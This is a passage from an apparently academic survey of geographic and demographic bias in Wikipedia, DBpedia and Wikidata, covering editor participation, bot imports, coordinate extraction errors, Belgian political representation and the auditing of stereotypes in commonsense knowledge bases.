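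Broadband again predicted participation, and further connections had a growing effect once a country had roughly 450,000. Because this figure is a count rather than a rate per person, large countries reach it more easily. Germany, with some 40 million households, passes it when about one household in ninety has broadband, while Qatar, with about two million residents in 2013, needed a connection for every four or five residents. Graham suggests that countries on the periphery may never reach a critical mass of editors, which would explain why the first few thousand connections have so little effect on participation.

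The 2015 paper also concludes that people editing from poorer parts of the world tend to write about richer parts. That seems true of the Middle East and North Africa but much less so of sub-Saharan Africa. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Explaining locally-contributed content in Wikipedia about Sub-Saharan Africa* (2014), which covers edits to English Wikipedia, most edits from the Middle East and North Africa concern other regions. Editors in sub-Saharan Africa devote nearly the same share of their work to their own region as North Americans and Europeans do, but there are so few of them that a modest number of outsiders can outweigh them.

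Only 16 per cent of Wikipedia content about sub-Saharan Africa came from within the region, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Digging deeper into the localness of participation in Sub-Saharan African Wikipedia content* (2014). That share depends heavily on South Africa, Uganda, Mauritius, Rwanda and Zimbabwe. Editors in Uganda and Malawi wrote mostly about the region, while those in Gambia and Swaziland were much less likely to, so generalizations about "poorer countries" miss large differences between them.

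The Arabic Wikipedia has enough editors, but their interests lie outside the Arab world. Quartz reported that it had 433 geotagged articles about Egypt and 2,428 about Italy. Few of the people who write about foreign countries in Arabic live in them. *Barriers to the Localness of Volunteered Geographic Information* (Sen, Ford and colleagues, 2015) reports that 39 per cent of the edition's citations were in articles about the United States, though less than 1 per cent of its edits came from there.

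Sen and colleagues studied 5.4 million edits made in the summer of 2014 to geotagged articles in 39 languages, and used IP addresses to identify the editors' countries. Language was the strongest predictor of whether edits about a country came from inside it. The odds are almost six times higher if the country's people natively speak the language of the Wikipedia edition, while doubling the number of broadband users raises them by only 12 per cent. Within a language, money and access still determine who takes part. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which Sen and colleagues estimate has 13 per cent of the world's French speakers, made essentially none of the edits to the French Wikipedia.

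This affects DBpedia directly, since most people use the release that draws on English articles. Countries whose residents write in English can contribute to English Wikipedia themselves, while those whose residents write in Amharic or Khmer depend on translators and foreigners. India, with more than 200 million people who speak English as a second language, supplied the fourth-largest group of editors to the English edition.

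### What editors can cite

Wikipedia bans original research and requires sources for key assertions. Someone who helped move the market in Ejura cannot add the date of the move to the town's article unless it has appeared in print or on a reliable website. The same rule applies to a market town in Bavaria, but a local newspaper there has probably reported such a move.

Official statistics help determine which places Wikipedia covers. Researchers on an Oxford Internet Institute project were surprised to find a lack of open government data among the main barriers. They write that without official lists of towns or figures for districts, it is hard to keep an article from being removed. Editors are also often unfamiliar with small but legitimate newspapers and books in other languages. *Uneven Openness* (Graham and Hogan, 2014), the project's report, identifies both problems in the Middle East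 and North Africa, where governments publish few open documents and Wikipedia's editors give the region's journalism little credit.

Sen and colleagues examined 7.5 million web pages cited in 79 language editions to see whose publications editors use. They trained a program to infer each publisher's country, and it was right for 91 per cent of hand-checked pages. Swedish publishers accounted for 93 per cent of the citations in articles about Sweden, while local publishers accounted for less than 0.2 per cent in articles about Chad, the Central African Republic, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

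The number of scholarly articles a country publishes was the best predictor of how often editors cite its own publishers. Each doubling of that number was associated with 41 per cent higher odds of a local citation. The method leaves out the roughly one in four citations with no web address, so it probably undercounts citations to publishers in countries that still publish mainly on paper.

When local sources exist, outsiders use them. In the Arabic Wikipedia's articles about Iran, 73 per cent of citations were to Iranian publishers, but only 9 per cent of edits came from Iran. Iran is the world's seventh-largest producer of books. In articles about neighbouring Iraq, where Arabic is an official language, 9 per cent of citations were local. So having publishers online may do more than having more Wikipedians to improve the accuracy and detail of what outsiders write about a country. However,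 Sen and colleagues measured where edits and citations came from, not the amount of coverage. A country can have a great deal of coverage with almost none of it local, as the United States does in Arabic.

### Whether articles attract more articles

An editor can correct an existing page in a minute, but starting a new one means finding sources, learning the conventions and perhaps defending the page from deletion. Graham argues that this makes coverage self-reinforcing, because new work goes to places that already have articles while the rest remain without coverage.

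Articles about the densely covered part of western and central Europe are on average slightly older than the rest, and editing there picked up much faster in 2005 and 2006, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. The European articles were shorter, with a median of 215 words against 260 elsewhere, so Europe's lead is in the number of articles.

An early lead that lasts does not prove that existing articles attract new ones. Germany had more broadband, editors and publishers than Ghana in both 2005 and 2012, so the gap would have widened even if existing articles had no influence. A better test is a place or language that suddenly gains many articles for an unrelated reason, as happened with Waray, a Philippine language with about 3.6 million speakers. A computer program had taken the Waray Wikipedia past one million articles by June 2014. In October 2026 it had about 1.27 million articles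 and 80 active users. The added articles did not bring in a community to maintain them. Most of them were not about the lives of Waray speakers, and readers in the Philippines overwhelmingly use the English edition, so a smaller number of more relevant articles might have done better.

### Articles written by programs

Lsjbot, a program belonging to the Swedish physicist Sverker Johansson, takes entries from online databases and fits them into prepared sentences. By July 2014 it had written 2.7 million articles, and it could add 10,000 on a good day (The ed17, 2014, *Bot-created Wikipedia articles covered in the Wall Street Journal*). That total apparently includes articles in Swedish and in two Philippine languages, Cebuano and Waray. A Wikipedia administrator found that a bot wrote 99.12 per cent of the Cebuano edition, according to GMA News' *Cebuano Wikipedia, the world's second-largest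 Wiki edition*.

Many of these articles describe species of plants and animals, but in 2015 and 2016 Lsjbot also added more than a million geographical articles to the Swedish edition. Graham's team analysed data from 2012, so these articles cannot be the reason Sweden had such good coverage. Anyone who repeated the analysis today would have to decide how to treat them, because a Swedish article about a hill in Kenya, for example, was generated from a database and not written by anyone in either country.

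Bots also draw on government lists. *Not at Home on the Range* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2019) compared rural and urban counties in the United States, using 218,709 geotagged articles from the English Wikipedia. Bots and batch-editing tools had produced 4.5 per cent of the text in a typical urban area and over 23 per cent in rural areas. Much of this text gives census counts of the people, households and families in each town. Editors who concentrate on the local area wrote over 37 per cent of the content in urban areas and under 5 per cent in the most rural ones.

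Rural areas are hard to cover because a rural county can have orders of magnitude more places per potential local editor than a city. The United States overcame this with a free, detailed census and volunteers who wrote programs to turn the data into articles. Many small American towns would otherwise have had little or no coverage. This is probably a large part of why the country leads so many counts of entities, and it has little to do with how interesting its small towns are. The drawback is that the articles resemble one another. Facts are easy to extract from a thousand articles with the same six census fields, but little except the numbers distinguishes one town from another.

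A single volunteer can also skew an edition's coverage by hand. In 2011 Graham mapped the Swahili Wikipedia and found an unusual number of articles about places in Turkey, a country with few Swahili speakers. Graham attributed such oddities to dedicated editors who write large numbers of very short articles on whatever interests them. In a small edition, one such editor can outweigh everyone else, so the Swahili edition's coverage of Turkey is poor evidence of what East Africans find important.

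### Germany and Vietnam in Wikidata

Wikidata is even more open to bulk imports than Wikipedia, because it stores facts in fields rather than sentences. Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Understanding Structured Knowledge Production*, examined the consequences for Germany and Vietnam, which have populations of similar size. They took everyone with German or Vietnamese citizenship in the Wikidata download of 31 July 2023 and retrieved up to 500 of the latest edits to each person's page.

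| | Germany | Vietnam | Germany ÷ Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with that citizenship | 290,750 | 4,744 | 61 |
| Facts per person | 20.88 | 13.03 | 1.6 |
| Languages with a name for the person | 23.31 | 10.76 | 2.2 |
| Links to Wikipedia and its sister projects | 2.47 | 2.97 | 0.8 |
| Edits by people, per page | 37.59 | 28.28 | 1.3 |
| Edits by bots, per page | 36.31 | 15.97 | 2.3 |
| Active users of the German or Vietnamese Wikipedia | 17,949 | 1,935 | 9 |
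| Wikidata editors who declare the language | 3,419 | 90 | 38 |

Wikidata listed 61 times as many Germans as Vietnamese, with about 1.6 times as many facts per person, so it held about 98 times as many facts about Germans overall. The gap per inhabitant is even wider, because Vietnam has roughly 100 million people and Germany has 84 million.

Vietnamese people lead on one measure, the number of links to Wikipedia editions and other projects, probably because of selection. Only 4,744 Vietnamese have an entry, and they are likely to be prominent people whom editors in several languages have written about. The German list includes much less prominent people, some with no Wikipedia article. Comparing the average German with the average Vietnamese therefore understates the gap between people of equal prominence.

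Ma and Zhang offer three reasons for the disparity: the amount of material already in each language's Wikipedia, the number of editors, and the work of bots. Their figures suggest that the first matters least, since the German Wikipedia has only 2.2 times as many articles as the Vietnamese one, far short of the 61-fold disparity. The ratio of editors who declare each language is closer to 61, although few Wikidata editors declare any language. Bots account for about two-thirds of the difference in edits per page. Their true share may be larger, because Ma and Zhang identified bots by account and so counted imports run from ordinary accounts as human work.

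A comparison of two countries cannot establish a cause, and Ma and Zhang call their explanations preliminary, but the choice of sources for bulk imports is a possible cause to investigate. A person who writes an import program chooses its source, and someone who reads German is more likely to choose a German library catalogue or register of politicians. Each such choice adds entries for thousands of people at once. These imports also help to explain why Wikidata's profile can differ from Wikipedia's. Ripoll and colleagues describe a study in which birth dates in Wikidata were less skewed towards recent times than those in other knowledge bases that draw on Wikipedia.

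### Whether there is less to record

None of this rules out the simpler explanation that rich countries have more notable things per head to record. Events provide the best test of this explanation because independent organisations keep lists of them.

*Uneven Coverage of Natural Disasters in Wikipedia* (Lorini, Saez-Trumper and colleagues, 2020) examined how well the English Wikipedia covers floods in different countries. The study merged three international disaster databases for February 2016 to May 2019, kept the 458 floods that appeared in at least two of them, and searched Wikipedia for each flood by place and date. Wikipedia covered floods with many deaths well, but its coverage leaned towards wealthy and English-speaking countries, above all the United States and Canada. Coverage was substantially lower for the poorest countries and for South America than for middle-income countries.

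Poor countries have plenty of floods. The United Nations estimates that people in the least developed countries are six times as likely as those in rich ones to be injured, displaced or made homeless by disasters, or to need emergency help. The disaster lists may also miss floods in poor countries, since one of the three relies partly on news reports. If so, Wikipedia probably misses those floods too, and the real gap is larger than the measured one.

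Wikipedia's coverage of terrorist attacks shows the same pattern. Lorini and colleagues cite a comparison with the Global Terrorism Database for 2015, in which Wikipedia covered about 78 per cent of attacks in Western countries and 28 per cent of those elsewhere. Fast Company Middle East reported that Thorsten Ruprechter and colleagues found that events in countries with a lower GDP per head were less likely to appear, whatever their size. Ruprechter gave the example of two attacks on the same day, one in Austria that killed 5 people and one in Kabul that killed 35. The German Wikipedia had no article on the Kabul attack.

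A lack of things to describe is therefore a poor explanation for gaps in coverage of events, but it may still explain gaps in coverage of institutions and of people whose fame depends on them.

Gaps in Wikipedia's coverage of floods could come from a shortage of editors or a shortage of sources, and the coverage alone can't show which. If no newspaper read by English-speaking editors has reported a flood in Niger, even a large group of editors has nothing to cite. Lorini and colleagues point to a 1965 study by Galtung and Ruge, which found that foreign news favoured events in "elite" nations. Wikipedia's editors may have inherited that preference by relying on newspapers.

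Cases where only one factor changes are more informative. Yemen's editors, newspapers and broadband are the same for both knowledge bases, which leaves bulk imports as the explanation for the ninetyfold difference between them. Iran has many publishers but few Arabic-language editors, and Arabic articles about it still rely on Iranian sources. Qatar is wealthy and well connected to the internet, but it has fewer articles than its size and number of edits predict.

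These cases suggest that lists and programs have the most influence on how many entities a place has, while the number of local editors and the supply of publications have more influence on who describes the place and how fully. This ranking is a judgement from a handful of cases, and it is weakest for people, whose entries also depend on fame. A government that published a clean list of its villages might add more entities for its country in a year than a decade of new broadband would, although the resulting entries would be as thin as those for rural Missouri.

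### Changes since 2012

The figures behind most of these explanations are more than ten years old, and many more people are online now. In the 2012 data, Africa had about 2.6 per cent of the geotagged articles. In 2025, Anusha Alikhan of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told SciDev.Net that Africa accounts for around 10 per cent of Wikipedia's articles but only 2 per cent of its editors (*African science and tech 'missing' from Wikipedia*).

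The rise from 2.6 to 10 per cent may not be a real improvement, because the two figures probably measure different things. The older figure is based on articles with coordinates in 44 languages. The newer one may also include biographies, history and other topics connected to Africa, but the article reporting it does not explain how the foundation counted. That article also gives Wikipedia's readership as 15 billion people, nearly twice the world's population, so at least one of its numbers has the wrong unit.

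Africa's share of the world's people has also grown, from about 14 per cent in the 2012 comparison to about 19 per cent, so its share of geotagged articles would have had to rise from 2.6 to about 3.5 per cent to keep the same representation ratio. The editor figure is less encouraging than the article figure. Africa has about a tenth of the editors its population would suggest (2 per cent of editors and 19 per cent of people), so outsiders and bots must have written much of whatever has been added. Repeating the 2012 count on the current editions, with the same geotag rules and bot-written articles counted separately, would show whether coverage of places has improved.

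## Location errors added by extraction and classification

Even when a town has a good Wikipedia article, the software that turns the article into DBpedia triples can omit the town's position or put it in the wrong country. A missing position is a gap, and a position in the wrong country is an error. A program can report that a position is missing, but it will return a false one like any other fact. A schema effect arises when the vocabulary cannot express a fact, such as which planet a pair of coordinates refers to.

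Extraction can create gaps as well as copy them from Wikipedia. A message from Dimitris K. (2014) on a DBpedia mailing list quotes a user, Alex Olieman, who had noticed that the Dutch edition's coordinates file omitted Delft, although the mappings for Delft's infobox looked correct. The same file included Donetsk, whose infobox nobody had mapped.

### Fifteen million points

In the main audit of location errors, *Moon Landing or Safari?* (2016), Janowicz, Hu and colleagues collected about 15 million features that had a latitude or longitude from DBpedia in several languages, GeoNames, Freebase and smaller collections such as the CIA World Factbook. They plotted the points without a base map. The outlines of the continents were visible, but so were a large × across the middle, regular grids, a block of surplus points in China and a second New Zealand in the Northern Hemisphere.

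Janowicz and colleagues looked for systematic errors, which come from faulty rules applied many times and can therefore be traced and corrected. They conclude that about 10 per cent of the spatial data in these collections is erroneous to some degree. They do not break this figure down, and their examples range from towns on the wrong continent to an area for Santa Barbara given to fourteen decimal places. The 10 per cent figure therefore does not mean that a tenth of places are in the wrong location.

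### How American towns reached China

The surplus points in China came mostly from DBpedia. Janowicz and colleagues traced them by comparing DBpedia's language editions, and reconstructed the error for a point on the coast near Santa Barbara, California.

1. English Wikipedia gives the position as 34.413N, 119.848W.
2. Spanish Wikipedia gives it as 34.413N, 119.848O, where O stands for *oeste*, west.
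3. The extraction script expects a plus or minus sign, or one of the English letters. It drops the O instead of replacing it with a W.
4. A longitude with no sign or letter counts as positive, which means east.
5. The point moves to 34.413N, 119.848E, on the coast of Jiangsu province in eastern China.

They inferred this from the data and did not quote the code. The misplaced features are sparser than the real ones in the United States, which supports the inference, because Spanish Wikipedia had fewer articles on American places. The second New Zealand needs a further explanation, because it requires a lost marker for south, and the Spanish word, *sur*, begins with the same letter as the English one. Reading every O as west would not help either, because in German the letter stands for *Ost*, east.

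The same fault is much harder to see in West Africa. Ejura, in Ghana, would move only about 300 km if its longitude lost its minus sign. On a map of the world nobody would notice, but Ghana would have one town fewer and Togo one more. Other common faults would have these effects on Ejura:

| Fault | Latitude | Longitude | Where Ejura would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.383 | −1.367 | Ghana |
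| Minus sign lost | 7.383 | 1.367 | Togo |
| Decimals dropped | 7 | −1 | Ghana, about 60 km away |
| Numbers swapped | −1.367 | 7.383 | Atlantic Ocean, off Gabon |
| Latitude copied into both fields | 7.383 | 7.383 | Nigeria |
| Lookup failed and returned zeros | 0 | 0 | Gulf of Guinea |

Janowicz and colleagues found all of these faults. Dropped decimals caused some of the grids. One arm of the × consists of features with the same number for latitude and longitude, which fall on a diagonal through the point where the equator meets the Greenwich meridian. The other arm presumably consists of features whose two numbers differ only in sign. Janowicz and colleagues attribute the × to scripts that mistook latitudes for longitudes, and also found entities with two latitudes and no longitude. Swapping the two values would not put points on a diagonal, so some scripts must have copied one value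 into both fields.

### What a range test misses

The obvious automatic check is whether latitudes lie between −90 and 90 and longitudes between −180 and 180. *Test-driven Evaluation of Linked Data Quality* (Kontokostas, Westphal et al., 2014) applied checks of this kind to version 3.9 of the English DBpedia. Only 9 entities had an impossible longitude, but 197,000 places had no coordinates, 28,000 entities had exactly the same coordinates as another, and 242,000 had coordinates but were not classified as places.

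The 9 does not show that the other longitudes were right, because every position in the table above passes the range test. Swapped coordinates fail this test only if the true longitude is more than 90 degrees from Greenwich. The test would catch a swap in California, Japan or Australia but miss one anywhere in Africa or in Europe west of the Urals.

Janowicz and colleagues suggest a stronger test, which compares a place's coordinates with its location as given in words in the knowledge base. Most of the American places whose coordinates fell in China still had triples that put them in a US county or state. The test would also catch the error that puts Ejura in Togo, if the program had reasonably accurate borders.

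### Zeros and oceans

Many mapping services return latitude 0 and longitude 0 when they fail to find a place. The error is so common that Natural Earth, a free set of map data, includes an imaginary "Null Island" there to flag it. That point is open sea in the Gulf of Guinea, less than 600 km from Ghana, so failed lookups from all over the world are placed off West Africa. A count by national borders would leave them out, but a search within a large enough distance of a place in West Africa would include them.

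GeoNames had an entry for the Earth itself in the Gulf of Guinea, with a population of 6,814,400,000 and a type otherwise used for parks and areas. Janowicz and colleagues wanted to add up the population within 500 miles of a point in the gulf, a reasonable query for a region with oil and piracy. The Earth's entry would have added the whole world's population to the total. Even without that entry, the query would have counted people in Lagos twice, as residents of the city and of Nigeria.

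Large features have a related problem, because most of these collections reduce everything to a single point. GeoNames placed the Atlantic Ocean at 10N, 25W, and DBpedia placed it at 0N, 30W, about 1,200 km away. Neither point is exactly false, but a program can draw false conclusions from them. Benjamin Guggenheim died in the Atlantic when the *Titanic* sank. A program that maps his place of death using DBpedia's coordinates for the Atlantic will plot it on the equator, some 5,000 km from the wreck.

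Representing places as points also makes statements of direction unreliable. DBpedia had 133,941 triples that give one place as north, south, east or west of another. Janowicz and colleagues tested 100,000 of them against DBpedia's own coordinates and found 26,420 inaccurate. Their numbers are not quite consistent, because they tested only triples in which both ends were places with coordinates, yet report that 55,928 triples failed that condition, which leaves just 78,013. If all the errors were among those, the rate was 34 per cent. Some of the triples did not relate two places, such as one that puts the number 20 north of Harrisburg, Pennsylvania.

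### The Moon landing in central Africa

DBpedia writes coordinates with the W3C Basic Geo vocabulary, which has terms for latitude, longitude and little else. The vocabulary's documentation assumes WGS84, the reference system that GPS uses for the Earth, but the vocabulary does not enforce this. DBpedia therefore used the same terms for places on the Moon and lost Wikipedia's note that they were on the Moon.

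One program that displays DBpedia data put the lunar crater Copernicus near the city of Sarh in Chad. The crater's lunar coordinates were probably treated as coordinates on Earth, and its longitude was probably changed from west to east. Copernicus lies at about 9.6° north and 20.1° west on the Moon. On Earth, those coordinates are in the Atlantic, about 700 km west of Guinea, and they fall in Chad only if the longitude is east.

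Janowicz and colleagues also queried DBpedia's April 2015 version for Tranquility Base, where Apollo 11 landed, and write that the result puts the Moon landing in southern Algeria. However, the first pair of coordinates their query returned, latitude 0.6875 and longitude 23.4333, is in the north of the Democratic Republic of Congo, about 200 km west of Kisangani. The pair falls in southern Algeria only if latitude and longitude are swapped. The US Geological Survey's entry for the site, *Statio Tranquillitatis*, gives latitude 0.80 and longitude 23.50, so DBpedia had the two numbers in the right order and the paper reversed them. The paper's main point still holds, because either order puts the Moon landing on Earth.

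The query returned four pairs, all the combinations of two latitudes and two longitudes. DBpedia probably held two slightly different positions for the site. Since it stored each number in a separate triple, a program could not tell which latitude went with which longitude. A carelessly written script could also misread the USGS entry, where the "Continent" field has the value "Europe" but describes the origin of the Latin name.

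Wikidata's format avoids the problem because a position has separate fields for the globe and for the precision of the measurement, as an example in *Exercise Sheet 12*, a set of university exercises, shows (Marx and Krötzsch, 2020). An editor can enter the Moon as the globe, though editors can still make mistakes.

### People with coordinates and towns that are cities

Places should have their own coordinates, while a person should have a birthplace that has coordinates. In DBpedia, 371,655 people had such a birthplace, but 1,893 people had coordinates directly, as did 5,086 events, 1,507 sports teams and 448 biological species. One of these people was Terry Fox, the Canadian runner who raised money for cancer research. His coordinates are those of a provincial park around a mountain named after him.

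These errors affect under half a per cent of the people that Janowicz and colleagues sorted in this way. Classification affects far more entities. The DBpedia announcement of the 2016-10 release lists 1.9 million entities with coordinates in the English edition but 840,000 classed as places. Counting places by class therefore leaves out more than half of the entities that counting by coordinates includes, and the two methods may rank countries differently.

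DBpedia's finer classes, such as town and city, are even less reliable. Janowicz and colleagues found 554 "towns" with more than 100,000 inhabitants, including Stuttgart, and 3,694 "cities" with fewer than 1,000, including Eureka, Utah, with 667. Utah law classifies every settlement with fewer than 1,000 people as a town, while Pennsylvania has only one legal town, Bloomsburg. Because the words have no common meaning even within the United States, DBpedia's distinction between towns and cities is partly error and partly an effect of the schema. A comparison of the number of "cities" in Ghana and Germany would therefore partly reflect editors' habits in choosing templates.

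A difference between schemas can also look like missing data. In their paper on bias, Janowicz and colleagues compared theatres in DBpedia and GeoNames. DBpedia's criteria are narrower, so an ordinary working theatre in Accra could be in GeoNames but not in DBpedia without a mistake in either. But both use the class name "Theater", so a program that follows the links between them may treat the theatre's absence from DBpedia as a gap.

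### What DBpedia has repaired

Janowicz and colleagues notified the publishers of the data and report that some of the problems were gone by the time their paper appeared, but they do not list which. Fixes to the code could not reach users quickly. Hofer, Hellmann and colleagues (2020) report in *The New DBpedia Release Cycle* that the core team failed to produce a full release for almost three years, from 2017 to 2019. Developers often ignored reported errors because reproducing one could require a complete extraction that took weeks.

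The process that replaced this one is much better suited to errors such as the Spanish O. When somebody reports a fault, a developer adds a typical article to a small sample of Wikipedia pages, writes a test that fails, and changes the code until the test passes. The tests on the sample run within minutes of every change. The developer then repeats the test on the next full release, in case the repair has damaged something else. Because the method depends on reports, a fault that shifts towns from California to China is more likely to get a test than one that shifts them from Ghana to Togo.

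The automatic checks that run without any report mostly look for errors of form, such as malformed web identifiers, terms that the vocabulary doesn't define, and badly written dates. A longitude of 119.848 is well formed and would pass. Other tests check whether values fall within a permitted range, but they have the weakness already described.

Hofer and colleagues also show how a repair can replace errors with missing data. In the generic part of the 2016 release, 4.4 million of 32.1 million date values (nearly 14 per cent) were malformed. In the 2019 release none were, because the software now deletes malformed statements, and the total had fallen to 28.2 million. Deletion is usually the right choice, but a language edition with unusual date formats will lose more facts than the English one unless somebody writes a parser for those formats.

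### Belgium in English and in Dutch

A knowledge base can misrepresent a country even if all its triples are true. In *Political representation bias in DBpedia and Wikidata*, Karadeniz, Berendt and colleagues (2023) describe an example they found while building Diversity Searcher, a tool that measures the diversity of people and organisations in news articles. The tool looks up each politician in a knowledge base, so the researchers checked how many it would find.

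| Politicians found | English DBpedia | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives | 143 | 2,996 |
| Members of the Flemish Parliament | 21 | 464 |
| Members of the US House of Representatives | 14,886 | 11,160 |

Wikidata had about 4 American representatives for every Belgian one, and the English DBpedia had about 100. Only about 11,000 people have ever sat in the House, so the DBpedia query must have counted others as well, but correcting for this would still leave a ratio of nearly 80 to 1. The Dutch DBpedia listed 701 members of the Belgian chamber, about five times as many as the English DBpedia.

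Fifteen of the 21 Flemish members belonged to one right-wing nationalist party, the N-VA, which held 35 of the 124 seats. Karadeniz and colleagues therefore compared each party's share of the Belgian politicians in all three sources with its share of seats in the national parliament, at seven dates from 1990 to 2020. Because some politicians change parties, they calculated a lower bound on each party's share, counting only politicians who had never belonged to another party, and an upper bound, counting everyone who had ever been a member. A party is certainly over-represented if its lower bound exceeds its share of seats.

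*Diversity and Bias in DBpedia and Wikidata as Challenges for Downstream Processing* (Berendt, Karadeniz and colleagues, 2023) reports that the N-VA accounted for more than 60 per cent of the politicians in the English DBpedia at the start of 2015, against 22 per cent in the 2014 election, a representation ratio of about 2.7. Wikidata's shares were close to the real ones.

The English figure is based on 52 politicians. (Berendt and colleagues give 52 as the number from the N-VA alone, but the longer paper gives it as the total for all parties.) About 32 articles are enough to produce a share of 60 per cent, and one keen editor could have written them. Each date before 2011 has fewer than 20 politicians, so the finding that the imbalance grew over time depends on the last three dates. Neither paper establishes why the N-VA has so many entries.

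In a tool such as Diversity Searcher, the imbalance can reverse the ranking of two articles. An article that quotes several left-wing politicians and several from the N-VA is more varied than one that quotes only the right and the extreme right. If the tool recognises hardly anyone on the left, it may score the second article higher.

The Dutch DBpedia has a different slant. It listed 355 Belgian politicians for 2015, and nearly 20 per cent belonged to the Christian democratic CD&V, compared with about 12 per cent nationally. French-speaking parties were under-represented, as expected in a source that draws on Dutch articles. When Karadeniz and colleagues switched the baseline to the Flemish Parliament, where only Flemish parties sit, Christian democrats were no longer over-represented. The Flemish right and extreme right were then under-represented in the later years, whereas the English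 DBpedia over-represented them.

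## When a statement about a place is a stereotype

Most of the members of the Flemish Parliament listed in the English DBpedia belonged to one nationalist party. Even if every entry was correct, a program could have wrongly concluded that most Flemish politicians are nationalists. DBpedia needed entries for more politicians to prevent this. Other knowledge bases contain such generalisations outright, because a volunteer typed them in or a program copied them from a web page, and the false ones need to be deleted.

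### Customs, selective facts and slurs

A statement in a knowledge base is a regional stereotype if it meets three conditions:

1. Its subject is the people of a place, or the place itself standing for them.
2. It attributes a trait to them as a group, without limiting the claim to an occasion, a period or some of the people.
3. The available evidence does not show that the trait is usual among them.

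The trait can be flattering or neutral as well as bad.

Under these conditions, describing a local custom is not stereotyping. *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues, 2022) describes CANDLE, a collection of statements about cultures that includes "The bride usually wears red in a traditional Chinese wedding." The words "usually" and "traditional" limit the claim, and people in China can confirm it. A triple such as (Chinese bride, wears, red) drops both words and comes closer to a stereotype. CANDLE stores whole sentences because triples often lose such nuances.

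A true statement about a place can mislead when similar statements about other places are missing. ConceptNet, a large commonsense knowledge base, contained the triple (greece, AtLocation, corrupt politicians). The triple is true, since every country has had corrupt politicians, but it misleads if few other countries have a similar one. Detecting this requires comparing triples across countries.

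A slur is an insulting name for a group and makes no claim that could be true or false. Speer (2021), who maintained ConceptNet, explains on the project's blog that slurs got in through dictionary entries. A dictionary can label a word offensive and advise against using it, but ConceptNet kept only the link between the slur and the ordinary word, so looking up the ordinary word could return a list of hateful synonyms. Version 5.8, released in May 2020, excludes definitions that Wiktionary labels offensive and uses a list compiled by hand to catch others. Speer could check the results only in English. The change made no significant difference to ConceptNet's benchmark scores.

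Other statements are harder to classify. *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from GenericsKB, a collection of general statements found mostly on web pages, and from COMeT, a model trained on ConceptNet. Two more come from collections about cultures, which are described in *StereoKG* (Deshpande, Ruiter and colleagues, 2022) and *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues* (Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum, 2024).

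| Statement | Where it appears | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese people are a very reclusive group | GenericsKB | Stereotype |
| (german, CapableOf, say an obscenity) | COMeT | Not a stereotype, since anyone who can speak can swear |
| (filipino, ReceivesAction, associate with terrorist act) | COMeT | Stereotype, unless it only reports what some people believe |
| Americans don't have free healthcare | StereoKG | A fact about policy, worded as one about people and false for some of them |
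| Bedouins are known for their nomadic lifestyle and hospitality | MANGO | Flattering stereotype, though "known for" makes it a report of a reputation |

The Filipino and Bedouin examples depend on wording that a program can easily lose. Some people may associate Filipinos with terrorism, but a model that treats the triple as a fact about Filipinos has learned a stereotype. Under the third condition, the statement about Chinese people counts as a stereotype until someone shows that most of them are reclusive, even if nobody has proved that they are sociable.

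### How much commonsense data comes from Wikipedia

A model can pick up stereotypes from a knowledge base that stores false generalisations as common sense, or from one that stores true facts chosen so narrowly that they give a false picture. The Flemish politicians are an example of narrow selection, as is a language-model test drawn from Wikidata in which the answer to most questions about religion is Islam. A model that learns rules from one-sided data can produce a generalisation that no single triple contained.

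DBpedia and Wikidata are more prone to narrow selection, because their triples mostly describe named people, places and things. The main audit of stereotypes covered ConceptNet and GenericsKB, which take little from Wikipedia.

Speer, Chin and Havasi (2017) report in *ConceptNet 5.5* that ConceptNet contains over 21 million links between words and phrases. Wiktionary, a dictionary that is a sister project of Wikipedia, supplied 18.1 million of them, or about 86 per cent. Six other sources, including a subset of DBpedia, supplied the rest, so DBpedia's share is below 14 per cent and probably far below it. According to Speer and colleagues, much of ConceptNet's character comes from online games and from Open Mind Common Sense, a website where volunteers typed in everyday facts. These supply links such as "a car is used for driving", but a volunteer could type in a prejudice just as easily.

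GenericsKB takes even less from Wikipedia. Bhakthavatsalam, Anastasiades and Clark (2020) define a generic as a blanket statement about a category, such as "Tigers are striped." They searched 1.7 billion sentences and kept 3.4 million. About 3.1 million of these came from a 2001 crawl of websites in the .edu domain, which mostly belong to American universities and colleges. Another 338,000 came from a set of science and general sentences, and only 13,000, or 0.4 per cent, came from the Simple English Wikipedia.

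Their filter also favours unqualified claims, because it rejects sentences that contain negations, digits, or modal verbs such as "would" and "should". It rejects "Not all Italian people drink coffee" and "About 40 per cent of Italian people drink coffee", but can accept "Italian people drink coffee". It does accept sentences that begin with "some" or "most". These rules make sense for collecting facts about trees, but when applied to nationalities they remove many of the sentences in which an author was careful.

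The newer *MGen* (2025) has about 4.1 million generic sentences, also mostly from web pages and academic papers. One exception is CultureAtlas, whose statements about cultures come from Wikipedia and Wikidata, according to *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (Tonga, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Stereotypes in ConceptNet or GenericsKB are therefore evidence about volunteers, dictionary editors and web authors, but very little evidence about DBpedia.

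### An audit of 329 groups

Mehrabi and colleagues began with 321 words for social groups from StereoSet, a test of stereotypes in language models, and added missing ones such as "Armenian". The resulting 329 targets fall into four categories: origin, gender, religion and profession. About half concern origin. A country and its people count as separate targets, as with "Ghana" and "Ghanaian".

They found more than 100,000 triples about these targets in ConceptNet 5.7 and about 30,000 sentences in GenericsKB-Best, a smaller, higher-quality version of GenericsKB. The two samples may overlap, because the makers of GenericsKB-Best generated about a quarter of its sentences from ConceptNet and two other databases.

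The audit had four steps:

1. Turn each triple into a sentence, so that (American, IsA, citizen_of_America) becomes "American is a citizen of America".
2. Hide the name of the group, so that the classifiers' own prejudices about it do not affect the result.
3. Label the sentence positive, negative or neutral with each of two classifiers. VADER measures sentiment, the emotional tone of the words, using a word list and rules. The other is a language model trained to judge regard, meaning how well or badly a sentence presents a group.
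4. Count the labels for each target.

For a target *t* with *n*(*t*) statements, of which *n*⁻(*t*) are negative and *n*⁺(*t*) positive, the overgeneralisation scores are

*O*⁻(*t*) = 100 × *n*⁻(*t*) / *n*(*t*)

*O*⁺(*t*) = 100 × *n*⁺(*t*) / *n*(*t*)

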